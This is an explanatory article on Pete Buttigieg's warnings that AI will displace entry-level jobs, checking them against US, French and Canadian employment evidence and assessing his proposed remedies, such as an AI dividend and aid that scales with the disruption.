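# Pete Buttigieg on AI job displacement and the policy response he proposes

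## What has Pete Buttigieg said AI will do to workers?

Pete Buttigieg is a Democratic politician who served two terms as mayor of South Bend, Indiana, ran for president in 2020, and was U.S. Secretary of Transportation from 2021 to 2025. He has held no office since. He lives in Michigan, where he considered running for office in 2025 but decided against it, and he spends much of his time giving talks and interviews and supporting other Democrats' campaigns. Interviewers regularly ask whether he will run for president in 2028, and through the spring of 2026 he said he had not decided. CNN's *The Situation Room* (2026) reported a July 2026 survey in which he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez led a hypothetical Democratic field in New Hampshire.

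Since mid-2025, Buttigieg has warned that artificial intelligence may eliminate a great many jobs within a few years, and that American politics is not preparing for it. The loss of jobs to technology or changes in trade is usually called job displacement. The term does not cover jobs that survive but whose tasks change. People who lose their jobs rely on the safety net, the public programmes that support people who lose income, such as unemployment insurance, health coverage and food aid.

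### The statements of 2025

On 13 May 2025, in a live conversation with The Ink, the writer Anand Giridharadas's newsletter, Buttigieg listed AI's transformation of labour, rising inequality and the crisis of democracy among the things the country had to face.

Buttigieg made his first full statement on 24 June in *We Are Still Underreacting on AI* (Buttigieg, 2025), an essay for his own newsletter. He wrote that several weeks of studying the technology had convinced him the country was "profoundly underreacting" and "dangerously underprepared". He acknowledged the physical dangers of AI but wanted to draw attention to "wealth and poverty, work and unemployment, citizenship and power, isolation and belonging". Work is one concern among several, and the essay gives no figure for job losses and no list of threatened occupations. Buttigieg expected some of the opportunities and challenges to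 arrive within three to five years, and he compared the coming changes with the Enlightenment and the Industrial Revolution, "only much more quickly".

Buttigieg wrote that the "we" who were underreacting certainly included the Democrats, and that neither the president nor the opposition had made clear what their AI policies were.

Buttigieg gave a figure a month later, in an interview with Steve Inskeep, a host of NPR's *Morning Edition*, published on 28 July as *Pete Buttigieg has a warning about AI*. Asked what the danger was, he set aside the "apocalyptic scenarios" and said the economic effects could cause the most disruption soonest. In three or four years, he said, "half of the entry level jobs might not be there".

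The size of Buttigieg's claim depends on the word "where". In Inskeep's text, which Inskeep edited lightly for clarity, Buttigieg says "We're talking about whole categories of jobs", and the figure of half comes in a new sentence. That reads as half of all entry-level jobs in the country. NPR played the clip again on 5 August, and the transcript of that broadcast, NPR's *An AI expert on the future of our workforce* (2025), has "whole categories of jobs where", with the figure in the same sentence. In this version, he was forecasting that certain occupations would lose half of their entry-level jobs, which is a much smaller claim and easier to defend. This version is probably closer to what he meant, since it accounts for every word. But he did not name the categories, so even the smaller claim is vague.

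He then compared the disruption to one from his childhood, the loss of auto jobs to trade and automation in the industrial Midwest in the 1990s. He said AI would be "ten times, maybe 100 times more disruptive" because it would affect more kinds of work and do so faster. He gave no count of the jobs lost in the 1990s, and his range is too wide to be a useful estimate, but it suggests that he expects a far larger disruption than the earlier one.

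The history behind the comparison begins before the 1990s. When Buttigieg became mayor of South Bend at 29, the city had a reputation as one of America's "dying" cities, with closed factories and a shrinking population, according to Duke University's account of a lecture he gave there. Its big employer had been the carmaker Studebaker, which failed in the 1960s. In a February 2026 interview with Reason, *Pete Buttigieg* (2026), he called that failure the city's "foundational trauma" and said he felt it everywhere growing up, though it happened some 20 years before he was born. This helps explain why he worries about what happens to a place long after the layoffs. The parallel is weaker for the cause of the layoffs, since he also said Studebaker went under partly because it failed to innovate.

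Buttigieg told NPR that the changes might be bigger and faster than anything "since the 17th century", and explained that he meant the Industrial Revolution, which he placed before the United States existed. Historians usually date it from the later 18th century, roughly when the country was founded. He seems to make this mistake habitually. In *AI will trigger ‘most profound restructuring of labor and capital’*, cperegin reposted an undated clip in which he told Giridharadas much the same thing, again counting from the 17th century. He may be confusing the Industrial Revolution with the Enlightenment, which he had paired with it in the essay and which did begin around then. The mistake matters little to his argument, which is about speed, because industrialisation took generations on either dating.

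The warning made little impression at the time. NPR's own write-up of the interview, *Pete Buttigieg warns Democrats can't go back to status quo* (2025), listed four key points, which included his beard but not AI.

In mid-August he discussed AI at a public event in Traverse City, Michigan, which the state's public radio network broadcast on 20 August. In the one passage on AI in Michigan Public's highlights, *Pete Buttigieg on the Democratic Party, AI, and his political future*, he said the issue "doesn't yet have an obvious partisan valence", so it would be hard to say what the Democratic or Republican view of it was. He also said that whole categories of professions would be "either wiped out or profoundly changed" in about five years.

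This forecast is softer than the one he gave NPR three weeks earlier. Its horizon is a little longer, and it no longer includes the figure of half. More importantly, "profoundly changed" includes jobs that survive, which are not displaced. A prediction that an occupation will either disappear or change a great deal is very likely to come true, but it is much less useful to a government estimating how many people will need help.

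Buttigieg also did not always raise the subject. On 17 September he spoke for an hour and a half at the University of Michigan with the technology journalist Kara Swisher. In the transcript, Ford School's *Pete Buttigieg & Kara Swisher* (2025), he mentions AI in passing, saying that it and social media are shaking "the foundations of knowledge". Neither of them brought up what AI might do to jobs.

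### Income, power and belonging

Buttigieg tends to mention several harms together in a sentence or two. They are worth considering separately because any one of them could happen without the others, and he has said far more about some than others.

He has said most about lost income. He claims that AI will do work that employers now pay people to do, that junior posts in many occupations will disappear, and that this will happen before workers or governments can adjust. Although he doesn't say so, people whose occupations shrink at the same time as many others would have fewer places to go than a laid-off autoworker, who could at least look for work in another industry or state. He did not explain in either the essay or the NPR interview why entry-level jobs would go first, nor did he consider whether new kinds of work might replace the old ones, as they did after earlier waves of automation.

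His second worry is that AI will concentrate wealth and power even further. He has raised it repeatedly, though never at length. He told Inskeep that this was "entirely possible", at a time when the country was already in "a crisis of inequality". Inskeep described the mechanism, in which employers replace people with technology that a very small number of owners could control. Money that a firm used to pay in wages then goes to whoever owns the software and the machines it runs on. This could happen with little unemployment, if people kept their jobs while their pay stood still and profits rose. Buttigieg also allowed that many jobs could vanish while the gains were widely shared, and mentioned a shorter working week and more money in people's pockets as the good outcome.

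He has been vaguer about power than about wealth. The essay lists "citizenship and power" among the stakes but does not elaborate. In the conversation with Swisher, he wondered whether the country needed to win over technology executives or to have "a policy framework where they can't dominate us". He was discussing the size of the technology companies and their closeness to President Trump, and did not connect the point to automation.

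Buttigieg has said very little about what AI will do to workers' sense of belonging and purpose. In the essay, he mentions "isolation and belonging", predicts that AI will soon alter "what it is like to be a human", and promises to say much more in the following months. In the NPR interview, he talked about jobs, money and inequality, but not about how losing work affects a person's sense of being useful. The closest he came at the Ford School was to include a job "that means something to you" in a list of things he wants for every American, but he was not talking about AI. His memories of South Bend suggest he believes that a town can lose more than wages when its main employer goes. A reader can fairly infer that he expects something similar from AI, but he has said too little to be credited with a worked-out view about AI and the meaning of work.

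### Why he treats displacement as a separate problem

Inskeep asked Buttigieg whether the answer was to stop AI or to regulate it. "It's just not realistic to believe you can stop it," Buttigieg said, noting that companies and researchers in China and many other places are also developing the technology. He called safety regulation important but said it would not address displacement by itself, because displacement is "not a question of how you regulate a piece of technology".

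In the essay, Buttigieg wrote that whether AI brings prosperity or deprivation is "not a technology problem but a social and political problem". Suppose a law requires developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, report accidents and protect users' data. A company could comply fully and still sell a product that does the work of a junior accountant. Good safety rules might even speed up displacement, because employers will hand over more work to a system that is safe and reliable. Whether the accountant can pay the rent afterwards depends on taxes, benefits, training and the job market rather than on the software.

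This was useful to say in the summer of 2025. As Inskeep pointed out, lawmakers had been calling AI the most important issue of their lifetimes since 2022 but had done little about it, and Congress had just come close to banning states from regulating it for ten years. That fight was over rules for the technology, and neither outcome would have helped workers who lost their jobs to it.

The distinction he draws is less clear than he suggests, though. A government could tax automation, restrict the use of AI in particular occupations, or slow the release of new models. These are all rules about technology, and they would all change how many people lose their jobs and when. Buttigieg's argument to Inskeep rules out stopping AI but doesn't address slowing it down, which is a gap because so much of his alarm is about speed.

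### The diagnosis in 2026

Buttigieg was still raising the subject in early 2026, mostly as a question. The issues he put to an audience at Dartmouth College on 20 February included how AI would affect the social contract between employers and employees, according to Dartmouth's *Pete Buttigieg Encourages Public Service* (2026).

In the *Reason* interview from the same month, Buttigieg described himself as "concerned to the point of being skeptical" about what AI could bring, but he also said it offered a chance to automate parts of the federal bureaucracy and cut the cost of administering health care. When his interviewer, Nick Gillespie, suggested that automation, not trade, had been the great disruptor of manufacturing work, Buttigieg replied by talking about insurance claims and unnecessary procedures. He did not mention the people who process the claims, whose jobs are presumably among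 those at risk. He has yet to say how he would weigh a cheaper health system against the harm to those workers.

Buttigieg restated his forecast most clearly in an interview with a student magazine, Harvard Political Review's *The New American Era*, which was online by 23 April 2026. He said "nobody truly knows" how much change is coming or how quickly, but the country could expect "at minimum" a level of job disruption like the one he saw in the industrial Midwest, "and potentially much more than that". In July 2025, by contrast, he had said AI would exceed the Midwest's disruption ten or a hundred times over. He did not repeat the claim about half of entry-level jobs in the interview, and his attention had moved to policies that would grow with the damage.

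This is more careful than what he told NPR, but he does not consider that if nobody knows how much change is coming, it might also turn out smaller than what happened to the Midwest. His timeline has barely changed. He said the disruption could come fast enough to affect current college students by the time they graduate, and a first-year student in the spring of 2026 would normally finish in 2029. His earlier estimate of three or four years, counted from July 2025, ends in the middle of 2028 or 2029. None of these dates has passed, so only early signs can support or contradict his predictions.

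The rest of his diagnosis is the same as in 2025, in places almost word for word. He still says the good outcome is a shorter week and more money, the bad one is concentrated wealth and power, and which one happens is "not a technology puzzle; it's a policy question". He again leaves belonging and purpose out of his answer on AI, though the interviewer went on to ask what advice he had for young people searching for an identity. He recommended good friends and time to think.

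By September 2026 the national debate about AI had shifted to safety. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed slowing the development of their models, while House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium". Buttigieg said the same day that he was "shocked" by Johnson's call not to rush, and that it was "deeply dangerous" to the American people for Congress "to sit on its hands", according to a post by the journalist Aaron Rupar (2026). The post included nothing else from the exchange except a question about what Congress had been doing all this time.

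In June 2025 Buttigieg had complained that politics was moving too slowly, and he was now making the same complaint about rules for the technology. He had also told Inskeep that nobody could stop AI, and had blamed much of the coming harm to workers on its speed. The laboratories' change of position affects that argument. If the companies building AI can agree to go slower, workers would have longer to adjust, and regulating the technology would be one way to deal with displacement after all.

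## Does the labour-market evidence bear out his warning?

In July 2025, Buttigieg told NPR that half of entry-level jobs might be gone by mid-2028 or mid-2029. It is too early to judge that forecast, but employment data can already show whether entry-level jobs are declining, and how fast.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had made a similar prediction two months earlier. He told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years. Buttigieg also used the figure of half and may have had Amodei's prediction in mind. Amodei's version is easier to test because it specifies a type of work and a level of unemployment, though his deadline could fall anywhere from May 2026 to May 2030.

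### Young workers in exposed occupations

NPR replayed Buttigieg's clip in August 2025 and invited Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, to respond. Brynjolfsson said that Buttigieg was "spot on" to raise the concern, and that AI was already beginning to affect entry-level jobs in software engineering and call centres. He did not endorse the figure of half, and he pointed out that new jobs were appearing while others disappeared.

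Later that month he and two colleagues published a study that is now probably the best-known evidence on the question. The latest version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, and tracks employment in each group after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

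By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. The study's main result is that young people's employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (89 workers rather than 110 for every 100 at the start). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of displacement across the whole economy.

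On this measure, Buttigieg's "half" would be a gap of 50%. The gap was 15% in July 2025, the month he spoke to NPR, and 19% in June 2026, so it has been widening by a little over four points a year. At that pace it would be about 32% in the middle of 2029, and it would have to widen more than twice as fast to reach 50% by then. That could happen, since AI is improving quickly and many firms are still working out how to use it. In a summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and his colleagues wrote that they do not know whether the trend will accelerate, stabilise or reverse.

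AI may also account for only part of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen about 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth. The difference halved to about 9 points once they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The drop after adjusting for education could mean that demand for graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. It could also mean that AI is best at the work graduates do, in which case the adjustment removes some of the effect the study was meant to find. Other reasons for caution are that employment in the more and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT existed, particularly during the pandemic, and that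 the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

Other objections have held up less well. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the original 2025 result. But the gap barely changes after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and it has kept widening long after rates peaked. It also persists when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, so programmers alone don't explain it.

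The best evidence that AI is involved comes from comparing occupations by how people use it. The Stanford economists used a classification of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly use it to help them work. Young people's employment fell only in the first group. It isn't obvious why interest rates or remote work would produce that pattern.

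The study also offers a reason why entry-level jobs would go first, which Buttigieg did not do. Language models are good at knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what a new graduate brings to a job. They are worse at what people learn by practice and from mentors. A firm may therefore need fewer beginners while its experienced staff become more productive.

### France and Canada

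SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young, AI-exposed workers in the United States and Britain. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that France's central bank published in October 2026, found that hiring of young people in France on permanent contracts had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the drop at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in their total number of employees.

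French employers expect this to change somewhat. Genre and Parpais reported on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, in which firms predicted a "moderately negative" effect on employment over the next three years. That period ends at about the same time as the one in Buttigieg's warning, but the firms expect a much milder effect than he does.

Statistics Canada economists, by contrast, examined labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased the rate at which people left or lost jobs, as CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reported. Young Canadians are finding it harder to get work, but the pattern mostly doesn't fit Buttigieg's argument. Between 2022 and 2026, the hiring rate for 15- to 29-year-olds fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure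 to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs most vulnerable to it. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, gave US tariffs, changes in immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic as other possible explanations. The hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs did fall more sharply, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but Mehdi suggested that firms were correcting for having hired too many programmers in 2020 and 2021.

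This matters because a researcher who looked only at exposed occupations could easily mistake a general slump in youth hiring for an effect of AI. But it does not settle the question, even for Canada. Bank of Canada researchers estimated that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers had grown from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025, according to the business publication The Logic. They found almost no difference in how often people lost or left jobs, and warned that AI alone might not be the cause.

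The evidence therefore supports a much weaker claim than Buttigieg's. In several countries, people, especially young people, now find it harder to get into AI-exposed occupations, and AI is a plausible cause of some of this. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concluded that research cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because firms still make only modest use of AI.

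### Why unemployment is still low

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, when payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That rate is low by historical standards and far below Amodei's 10 to 20%, but it is compatible with the Stanford findings.

The main reason is that firms are cutting back on hiring rather than laying people off. If a company doesn't replace a junior analyst who leaves for another job, nobody becomes unemployed. The graduate who would have filled the post may take a job in a less exposed occupation, stay in education or give up looking, and the official unemployment rate does not count these people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that both hiring and departures have fallen since 2022 at every age, which economists call a "low hire, low fire" market. People struggle to get a first job in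 such a market, even though those already employed are fairly secure.

Workers aged 22 to 25 are also a small group, making up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. Growth in less exposed occupations offset most of their losses in the exposed ones, so their total employment fell by only 1.9%, which is less than 0.2% of all employment in the sample.

Layoff counts suggest an equally modest effect. Goldman Sachs found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Companies have reasons to blame AI or to keep quiet about it, so the count could be too high or too low. More importantly, it excludes jobs that firms chose not to fill. Buttigieg's warning that the jobs "might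 not be there" covers unfilled jobs as well as layoffs, and if he is right, the damage may show up in young people's hiring long before it shows up in unemployment.

### Ten or a hundred times the Midwest

Buttigieg gave no figure for the auto jobs lost in the Midwest in the 1990s, so any test of his comparison with that period needs a stand-in. David Autor, an MIT economist, said in 2017 that Chinese imports had eliminated as many as a million American jobs between 2000 and 2007, according to NTD's *I Remain Very Skeptical AI Is Going to Destroy Everyone’s Job* (2025). His estimate covers a later period and the whole country, and it leaves out automation.

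Ten times a million jobs is 10 million, or about 6% of the roughly 160 million in the United States, and a hundred times is 100 million, or more than 60%. Autor also said that imports caused up to 40% of the fall in manufacturing jobs in those years, which implies that manufacturing lost at least 2.5 million jobs from all causes. This may be the fairer starting point, since Buttigieg mentioned both trade and automation. Ten times 2.5 million is 25 million, or about 16% of all jobs, and a hundred times is 250 million, which is more jobs than the country has.

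The lower figure would be a catastrophe but is at least possible. However, it is hard to reconcile with his forecast about entry-level jobs. If 22- to 25-year-olds are under a tenth of the workforce, and 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022, as in the ADP sample, then losing half of those jobs would eliminate fewer than five million, or under 3% of all jobs in the country. Age is only a rough guide to who holds an entry-level job. Still, to displace ten times as many people as Chinese imports did, AI would probably have to eliminate many jobs well above entry level.

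A more charitable reading is that Buttigieg used "ten times, maybe 100 times" to stress the breadth and speed of the change, not to count jobs. He has a good case on breadth, because the occupations exposed to AI span much of office work, whereas the auto losses hit one industry and the towns that depended on it. His case on speed is weaker so far, because total employment in the ADP sample was still growing three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

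Brynjolfsson called the Midwest "a very apt analogy", but for a different reason, which does not depend on any multiple. He told NPR that the country had done a poor job of compensating the people trade left behind, and that it would be a catastrophe to repeat the mistake with a technology that will also create enormous wealth.

### The sceptics in the White House

Vice President JD Vance rejected this kind of comparison in early August 2025, in a reply to the journalist Leighton Woodhouse. Vance wrote that likening globalisation to technological progress was "very wrong", since the link between automation and past job losses was "very weak" and offshoring, outsourcing and migration had caused most of the damage. Some research supports him. A 2018 National Bureau of Economic Research study, cited by NTD, found that Chinese imports had reduced employment more than twice as much as robots had.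 Buttigieg was probably too quick to treat trade and automation as equal causes of the Midwest's decline. But the record of factory robots is weak evidence about software that can do office work, and a town that loses its main employer suffers whatever the cause. Vance was also "very skeptical" that AI would destroy "everyone's job", a much bigger claim than Buttigieg made.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote the same month that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Sacks argued that models need people to give them context, prompt them heavily and check what they produce, so workers would lose their jobs only to others who used AI better. Total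 employment figures have so far been consistent with this view. His description of the models is out of date, however, since AI agents now often complete long software tasks with little help. Even if he is right that someone must check the output, that person is likely to be an experienced employee who can tell when it is wrong. Buttigieg was talking about a 22-year-old looking for a first job, for whom Sacks's argument is much less reassuring.

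## What remedies has he proposed or favoured?

Buttigieg ended his June 2025 essay by promising to "help develop our response while there is still time", but he didn't name a remedy in it. He has suggested remedies almost entirely in interviews, usually in a sentence or two. Only a few are responses to AI. The others, such as higher taxes on the rich, are policies he supports anyway that might also help displaced workers.

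### A dividend instead of a basic income

Anand Giridharadas asked Buttigieg whether he favoured universal basic income (UBI). According to cperegin's summary of the clip, Buttigieg said he was more interested in giving people dividends from the value of technologies that American taxpayers had invested in, such as AI and the internet. The summary paraphrases him, so his own words may have been firmer or more tentative.

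The exchange probably comes from Buttigieg's live conversation with Giridharadas on 13 May 2025. The Ink's account of that event doesn't mention UBI, but the two discussed AI and labour, and Giridharadas asked whether Buttigieg now wanted bolder policies than in his 2020 campaign. If the date is right, Buttigieg's most specific idea is also his earliest, and he left it out of the essay he published six weeks later.

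UBI is a regular cash payment to every individual, whatever their income or work, with no conditions on how they spend it. Its supporters usually argue that everyone should have enough to live on, or that people should be free to turn down terrible jobs. The government sets the amount first and then finds the money, normally from general taxation.

An AI dividend could look identical to a basic income to the person receiving it, but its supporters argue that the public helped pay for the technology and so should get a return, as any investor would. The payment comes from a particular source of wealth and rises and falls with it. A dividend may be easier to defend politically, since nobody has to agree that people deserve an income without working. But it isn't guaranteed to cover the rent, and it could be very small in its early years.

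The argument from ownership is much older than AI. In 1797 Thomas Paine proposed paying everyone a lump sum at 21 and a yearly pension from 50. He reasoned that the earth had once been common property, so landowners owed the rest of the community rent for it.

Alaska has the best-known working version. The state puts part of its oil revenue into a state-owned investment fund and pays residents a yearly dividend. The fund holds over $89 billion and paid each Alaskan $1,000 in 2025, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, which describes a proposed national fund for AI.

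Alaska could pay a dividend because it owned the land the oil came from. The federal government has no similar claim on AI companies. It funded decades of research in universities and laboratories, but mostly through grants, and took no shares in the firms that later used the results. To pay a dividend, it would have to tax those firms, buy shares in them, or demand shares in return for something they want, such as public land or government contracts. Buttigieg has not said which he would choose.

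People also disagree about how much the public contributed. In his February 2026 interview with Reason, Buttigieg described the internet as "literally created by the federal government". Nick Gillespie replied that this overstated the government's role, because universities and private firms had worked out how to build the network. Buttigieg was explaining why governments should fund what industry won't, and he didn't mention dividends, but his case for a dividend starts from the same premise. Gillespie's objection weakens that case but doesn't defeat it, because taxpayers who paid for only part of a technology still have a claim to a smaller share. That share would be very hard to calculate for AI, since private companies have paid for most of the recent computing.

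Betsey Stevenson, an economist at the University of Michigan, avoids this problem by justifying an AI dividend differently. In October 2025 she argued that consumers should receive dividends for engaging with companies that use their data, according to the Ford School's *On with Kara Swisher*. Nobody would have to settle who funded which research. But a payment for data might go only to people who use those companies' products, whereas Buttigieg's reasoning supports paying all citizens.

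### Help that grows with the disruption

In the spring of 2026, Buttigieg told the Harvard Political Review that the best responses to AI would "scale with the level of disruption". He added that the best policies would take the wealth AI creates and "apply it in order to cushion what people are experiencing". He gave no example of such a policy.

Unemployment insurance already partly works this way. In most states, people who lose their jobs can draw benefits for up to 26 weeks. Under the federal Extended Benefits programme, a state adds up to 13 weeks when at least 5% of its insured workers are claiming benefits and that share is at least a fifth higher than at the same time in the previous two years. States can also choose to use the total unemployment rate, adding up to 13 weeks when it reaches 6.5% and up to 20 weeks when it reaches 8%, provided the rate is at least a tenth higher than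 it was a year or two earlier.

The main advantage of such a rule is that legislators can agree on what should happen in each case even if they disagree about whether AI will displace one million people or 20 million. If the losses never arrive, the programme costs almost nothing. The rule fits Buttigieg's admission that nobody knows how much change is coming, and it is probably the best idea he has offered.

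However, its success would depend on the trigger, and the existing triggers are badly suited to AI. US unemployment is far below the level that would trigger the extra weeks, even though young people are already losing ground in AI-exposed occupations. Unemployment insurance also requires recent earnings, which graduates who can't find a first job usually don't have, so it would give nothing to the people Buttigieg has worried about most. A response that scales up to help them would need a different trigger, such as hiring in exposed occupations, and a benefit open to people who have never worked.

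The comparison with earlier years causes another problem. If AI pushed a state's unemployment rate from 4% to 9% and it stayed there, after about two years the rate would no longer be higher than in the recent past, and under that rule the extra weeks would stop. Congress designed the programme for recessions, after which most jobs come back, but jobs lost to AI may not.

Buttigieg's two sentences describe spending that would grow with the harm to workers and funding that would grow with AI's profits. The two may not grow together. An AI developer could lose money for years while its customers cut jobs, or much of the gain could go to consumers through lower prices, where it is harder to tax. A government that relied on AI's wealth alone might have to borrow when the need was greatest. A dividend would have the same weakness, and most of its money would go to people who still had jobs.

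### A shorter week and more money

Buttigieg described a good outcome to Inskeep in 2025 and to the Harvard Political Review in 2026, in which people have a shorter working week and more money in their pockets, but he did not say how to achieve it. He told Inskeep that it was "theoretically" possible, but warned that people had heard this promise before and that "often the opposite has happened".

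Higher productivity wouldn't automatically lead to a shorter week at the same pay. Someone who goes from 40 hours a week to 32 on the same weekly pay earns 25% more per hour, so the employer breaks even only if each hour of work produces about 25% more. AI could plausibly achieve that in some offices. But an employer with such a gain could get the same output by dismissing one worker in five and leaving the others on 40 hours, and could then keep the savings.

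Governments and unions can push employers towards shorter hours. Congress could require overtime pay after 32 hours instead of 40, and unions could bargain for shorter hours at full pay. Many states also run work-sharing schemes, in which a firm cuts everyone's hours instead of laying people off and the state makes up part of the lost wages. Without such measures, a shorter week depends on employers choosing to offer it, and Buttigieg's own warning is a good reason not to rely on that.

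### Taxes and workers' bargaining power

Buttigieg has views on taxes and workers' bargaining power, but he has not presented them as a response to AI. Taxes would determine how much of the wealth from AI the government could redistribute, and bargaining power would affect how much workers received directly as pay or time off.

His most detailed recent remarks on tax came in the *All-In* episode of 30 October 2025. The hosts, who are technology investors, asked whether he would ever support a wealth tax. "In principle, maybe," he said. He thought the wealthiest Americans paid too little, and that a wealth tax was one of many ways to change that. The hosts mentioned a proposed tax on top earners in New York City and a 5% wealth tax on billionaires in California. Buttigieg said he didn't know the details, but both sounded "further than I would go".

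Each year, a wealth tax takes a percentage of what a person owns, much as a property tax does with a house. Buttigieg's reason for considering one is that the richest people receive less and less of their gains as income. If a founder's shares double in value, the founder owes no income tax on the increase until selling them.

This reasoning applies well to fortunes made from AI, though Buttigieg didn't make the connection. If AI moves income from employees to the owners of software and data centres, a government that depends heavily on taxing wages will collect less just as more people need help. Some tax on capital would then be the obvious way to pay for the cushion he wants. But he told *All-In* that he didn't want taxes so extreme that they crushed wealth creation, and he has not said what level of tax would do that.

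In 2026 he has kept to the general principle. He told Reason in February that giant corporations should pay some tax and that the very wealthy shouldn't pay proportionately less than teachers and firefighters. In May he told CNN's *State of the Union* (2026) that most Americans wanted higher wages, strong worker protections and the wealthy to pay their fair share. In July, according to Webull's *Pete Buttigieg Says America Can Afford 'Good Roads, Schools and Health Care'*, he argued on X that the country could afford better public services and criticised a tax system that favours the wealthy over workers.

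He was far more specific about bargaining power during his first presidential campaign. According to a critical account in Reason (2019), his 2019 labour plan aimed to double the share of workers in unions, then about one in ten. It targeted companies such as Uber, Lyft and Google that rely on workers they don't directly employ. US law doesn't give independent contractors a protected right to form a union, so drivers whom Uber classes as contractors can't make the company negotiate. The plan also criticised McDonald's for refusing to bargain with its franchisees' workers.

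Stronger unions could affect how employers use AI. Hollywood writers, for example, won limits on it in their 2023 contract. But a union mainly protects people who already have jobs. It might persuade a firm to spare its current staff by hiring fewer beginners, which would make the entry-level problem worse.

Buttigieg has not said whether he would revive the 2019 plan in response to AI. He told Reason that government could have a role "if your boss can make you unfree", but he was explaining his idea of freedom, not talking about AI. The closest he has come is the question he raised at Dartmouth about AI and the social contract.

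### Retraining and the safety net

Buttigieg does not appear to have proposed any retraining programme for AI, though politicians often propose retraining in response to automation. He may doubt its value. He told *All-In* that some laid-off workers in the industrial Midwest had retrained and found jobs in growing fields, but that the new job "wasn't who they thought they were". Retraining had restored their income but not their sense of identity or belonging.

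Retraining workers displaced by AI would also be harder to plan. An autoworker in the 1990s could learn a trade that was fairly sure to exist ten years later, but today's junior programmer and the government paying for the course both have to guess which office skills AI will acquire next.

He doesn't appear to have proposed any specific change to the safety net in response to AI either. On CNN he said that Democrats were for Medicaid, wider access to health insurance and paid parental and family leave, but he was discussing what the party should offer voters in general. Health coverage is the most relevant of these to displacement, because most working-age Americans get their insurance through an employer and can lose it along with the job. In 2020 he ran on letting anyone join a public insurance plan. That would help a displaced worker more than most of what he has said about AI, but he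 hasn't argued for it as a response to displacement.

### Regulation

Buttigieg supports safety rules for AI but told Inskeep that they would not address job displacement. His views on driverless cars show how safety and displacement are separate issues. He told *All-In* that some of the technology was already safer than human drivers, who kill more than 100 people a day on American roads. As transportation secretary, he had wanted to be cautious so that people would see the cars working safely and accept them, but he later thought the government could or should have done more to speed up adoption.

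He may well be right about the lives saved, but in that answer he mentioned people who drive for a living only to praise some truckers' safety records. Officials who decide how soon driverless trucks may use the roads also decide how long truckers have to prepare for losing their work. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a framework for protecting workers from AI's effects, includes both "brakes" and "buffers", while Buttigieg's ideas about displacement are almost all buffers.

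Buttigieg criticized Congress in September 2026, after the leading laboratories had endorsed slowing AI development, which might suggest that he has become more interested in slowing it too. But he is not known to have named a bill he wanted Congress to pass, or to have said that slower development would give workers time to adjust.

### Money and purpose

A dividend, a cushion and a shorter week would all give people money or time. David Autor, the MIT economist, argues that cash cannot restore lost dignity. If he is right, an accountant who loses her job but still receives her full salary from the government is worse off, because she no longer has evidence that other people need her skills. That would mean governments should work at least as hard to keep people employed as to pay those who aren't.

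Stevenson doubts, with some reason, that work gives most people meaning. Many jobs are dull or exhausting, and people do them for the pay. Hardly anyone considers retired people undignified for not having jobs. If most workers would gladly give up their jobs as long as they kept their wages, displacement is mainly a problem of income, and a large enough dividend would solve most of it.

Part of the disagreement may be about circumstances. Being laid off while your neighbours keep their jobs is humiliating in a way that working less because everyone works less is not. Autor's argument is strongest in the first case, which is more likely over the next few years because AI will not reach every occupation at once.

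Buttigieg is closer to Autor. He had said little about purpose in the summer of 2025, but that October he said on *All-In* that Midwestern workers had suffered a displacement "deeper" than the economic one, which had led fairly directly to today's populism and nationalism. He expected white-collar workers to suffer more, because most of those he knows draw even more of their identity from their jobs than autoworkers do. That may be true of his acquaintances in law and software, but it is less obviously true of call-centre workers, whose jobs are among the most exposed.

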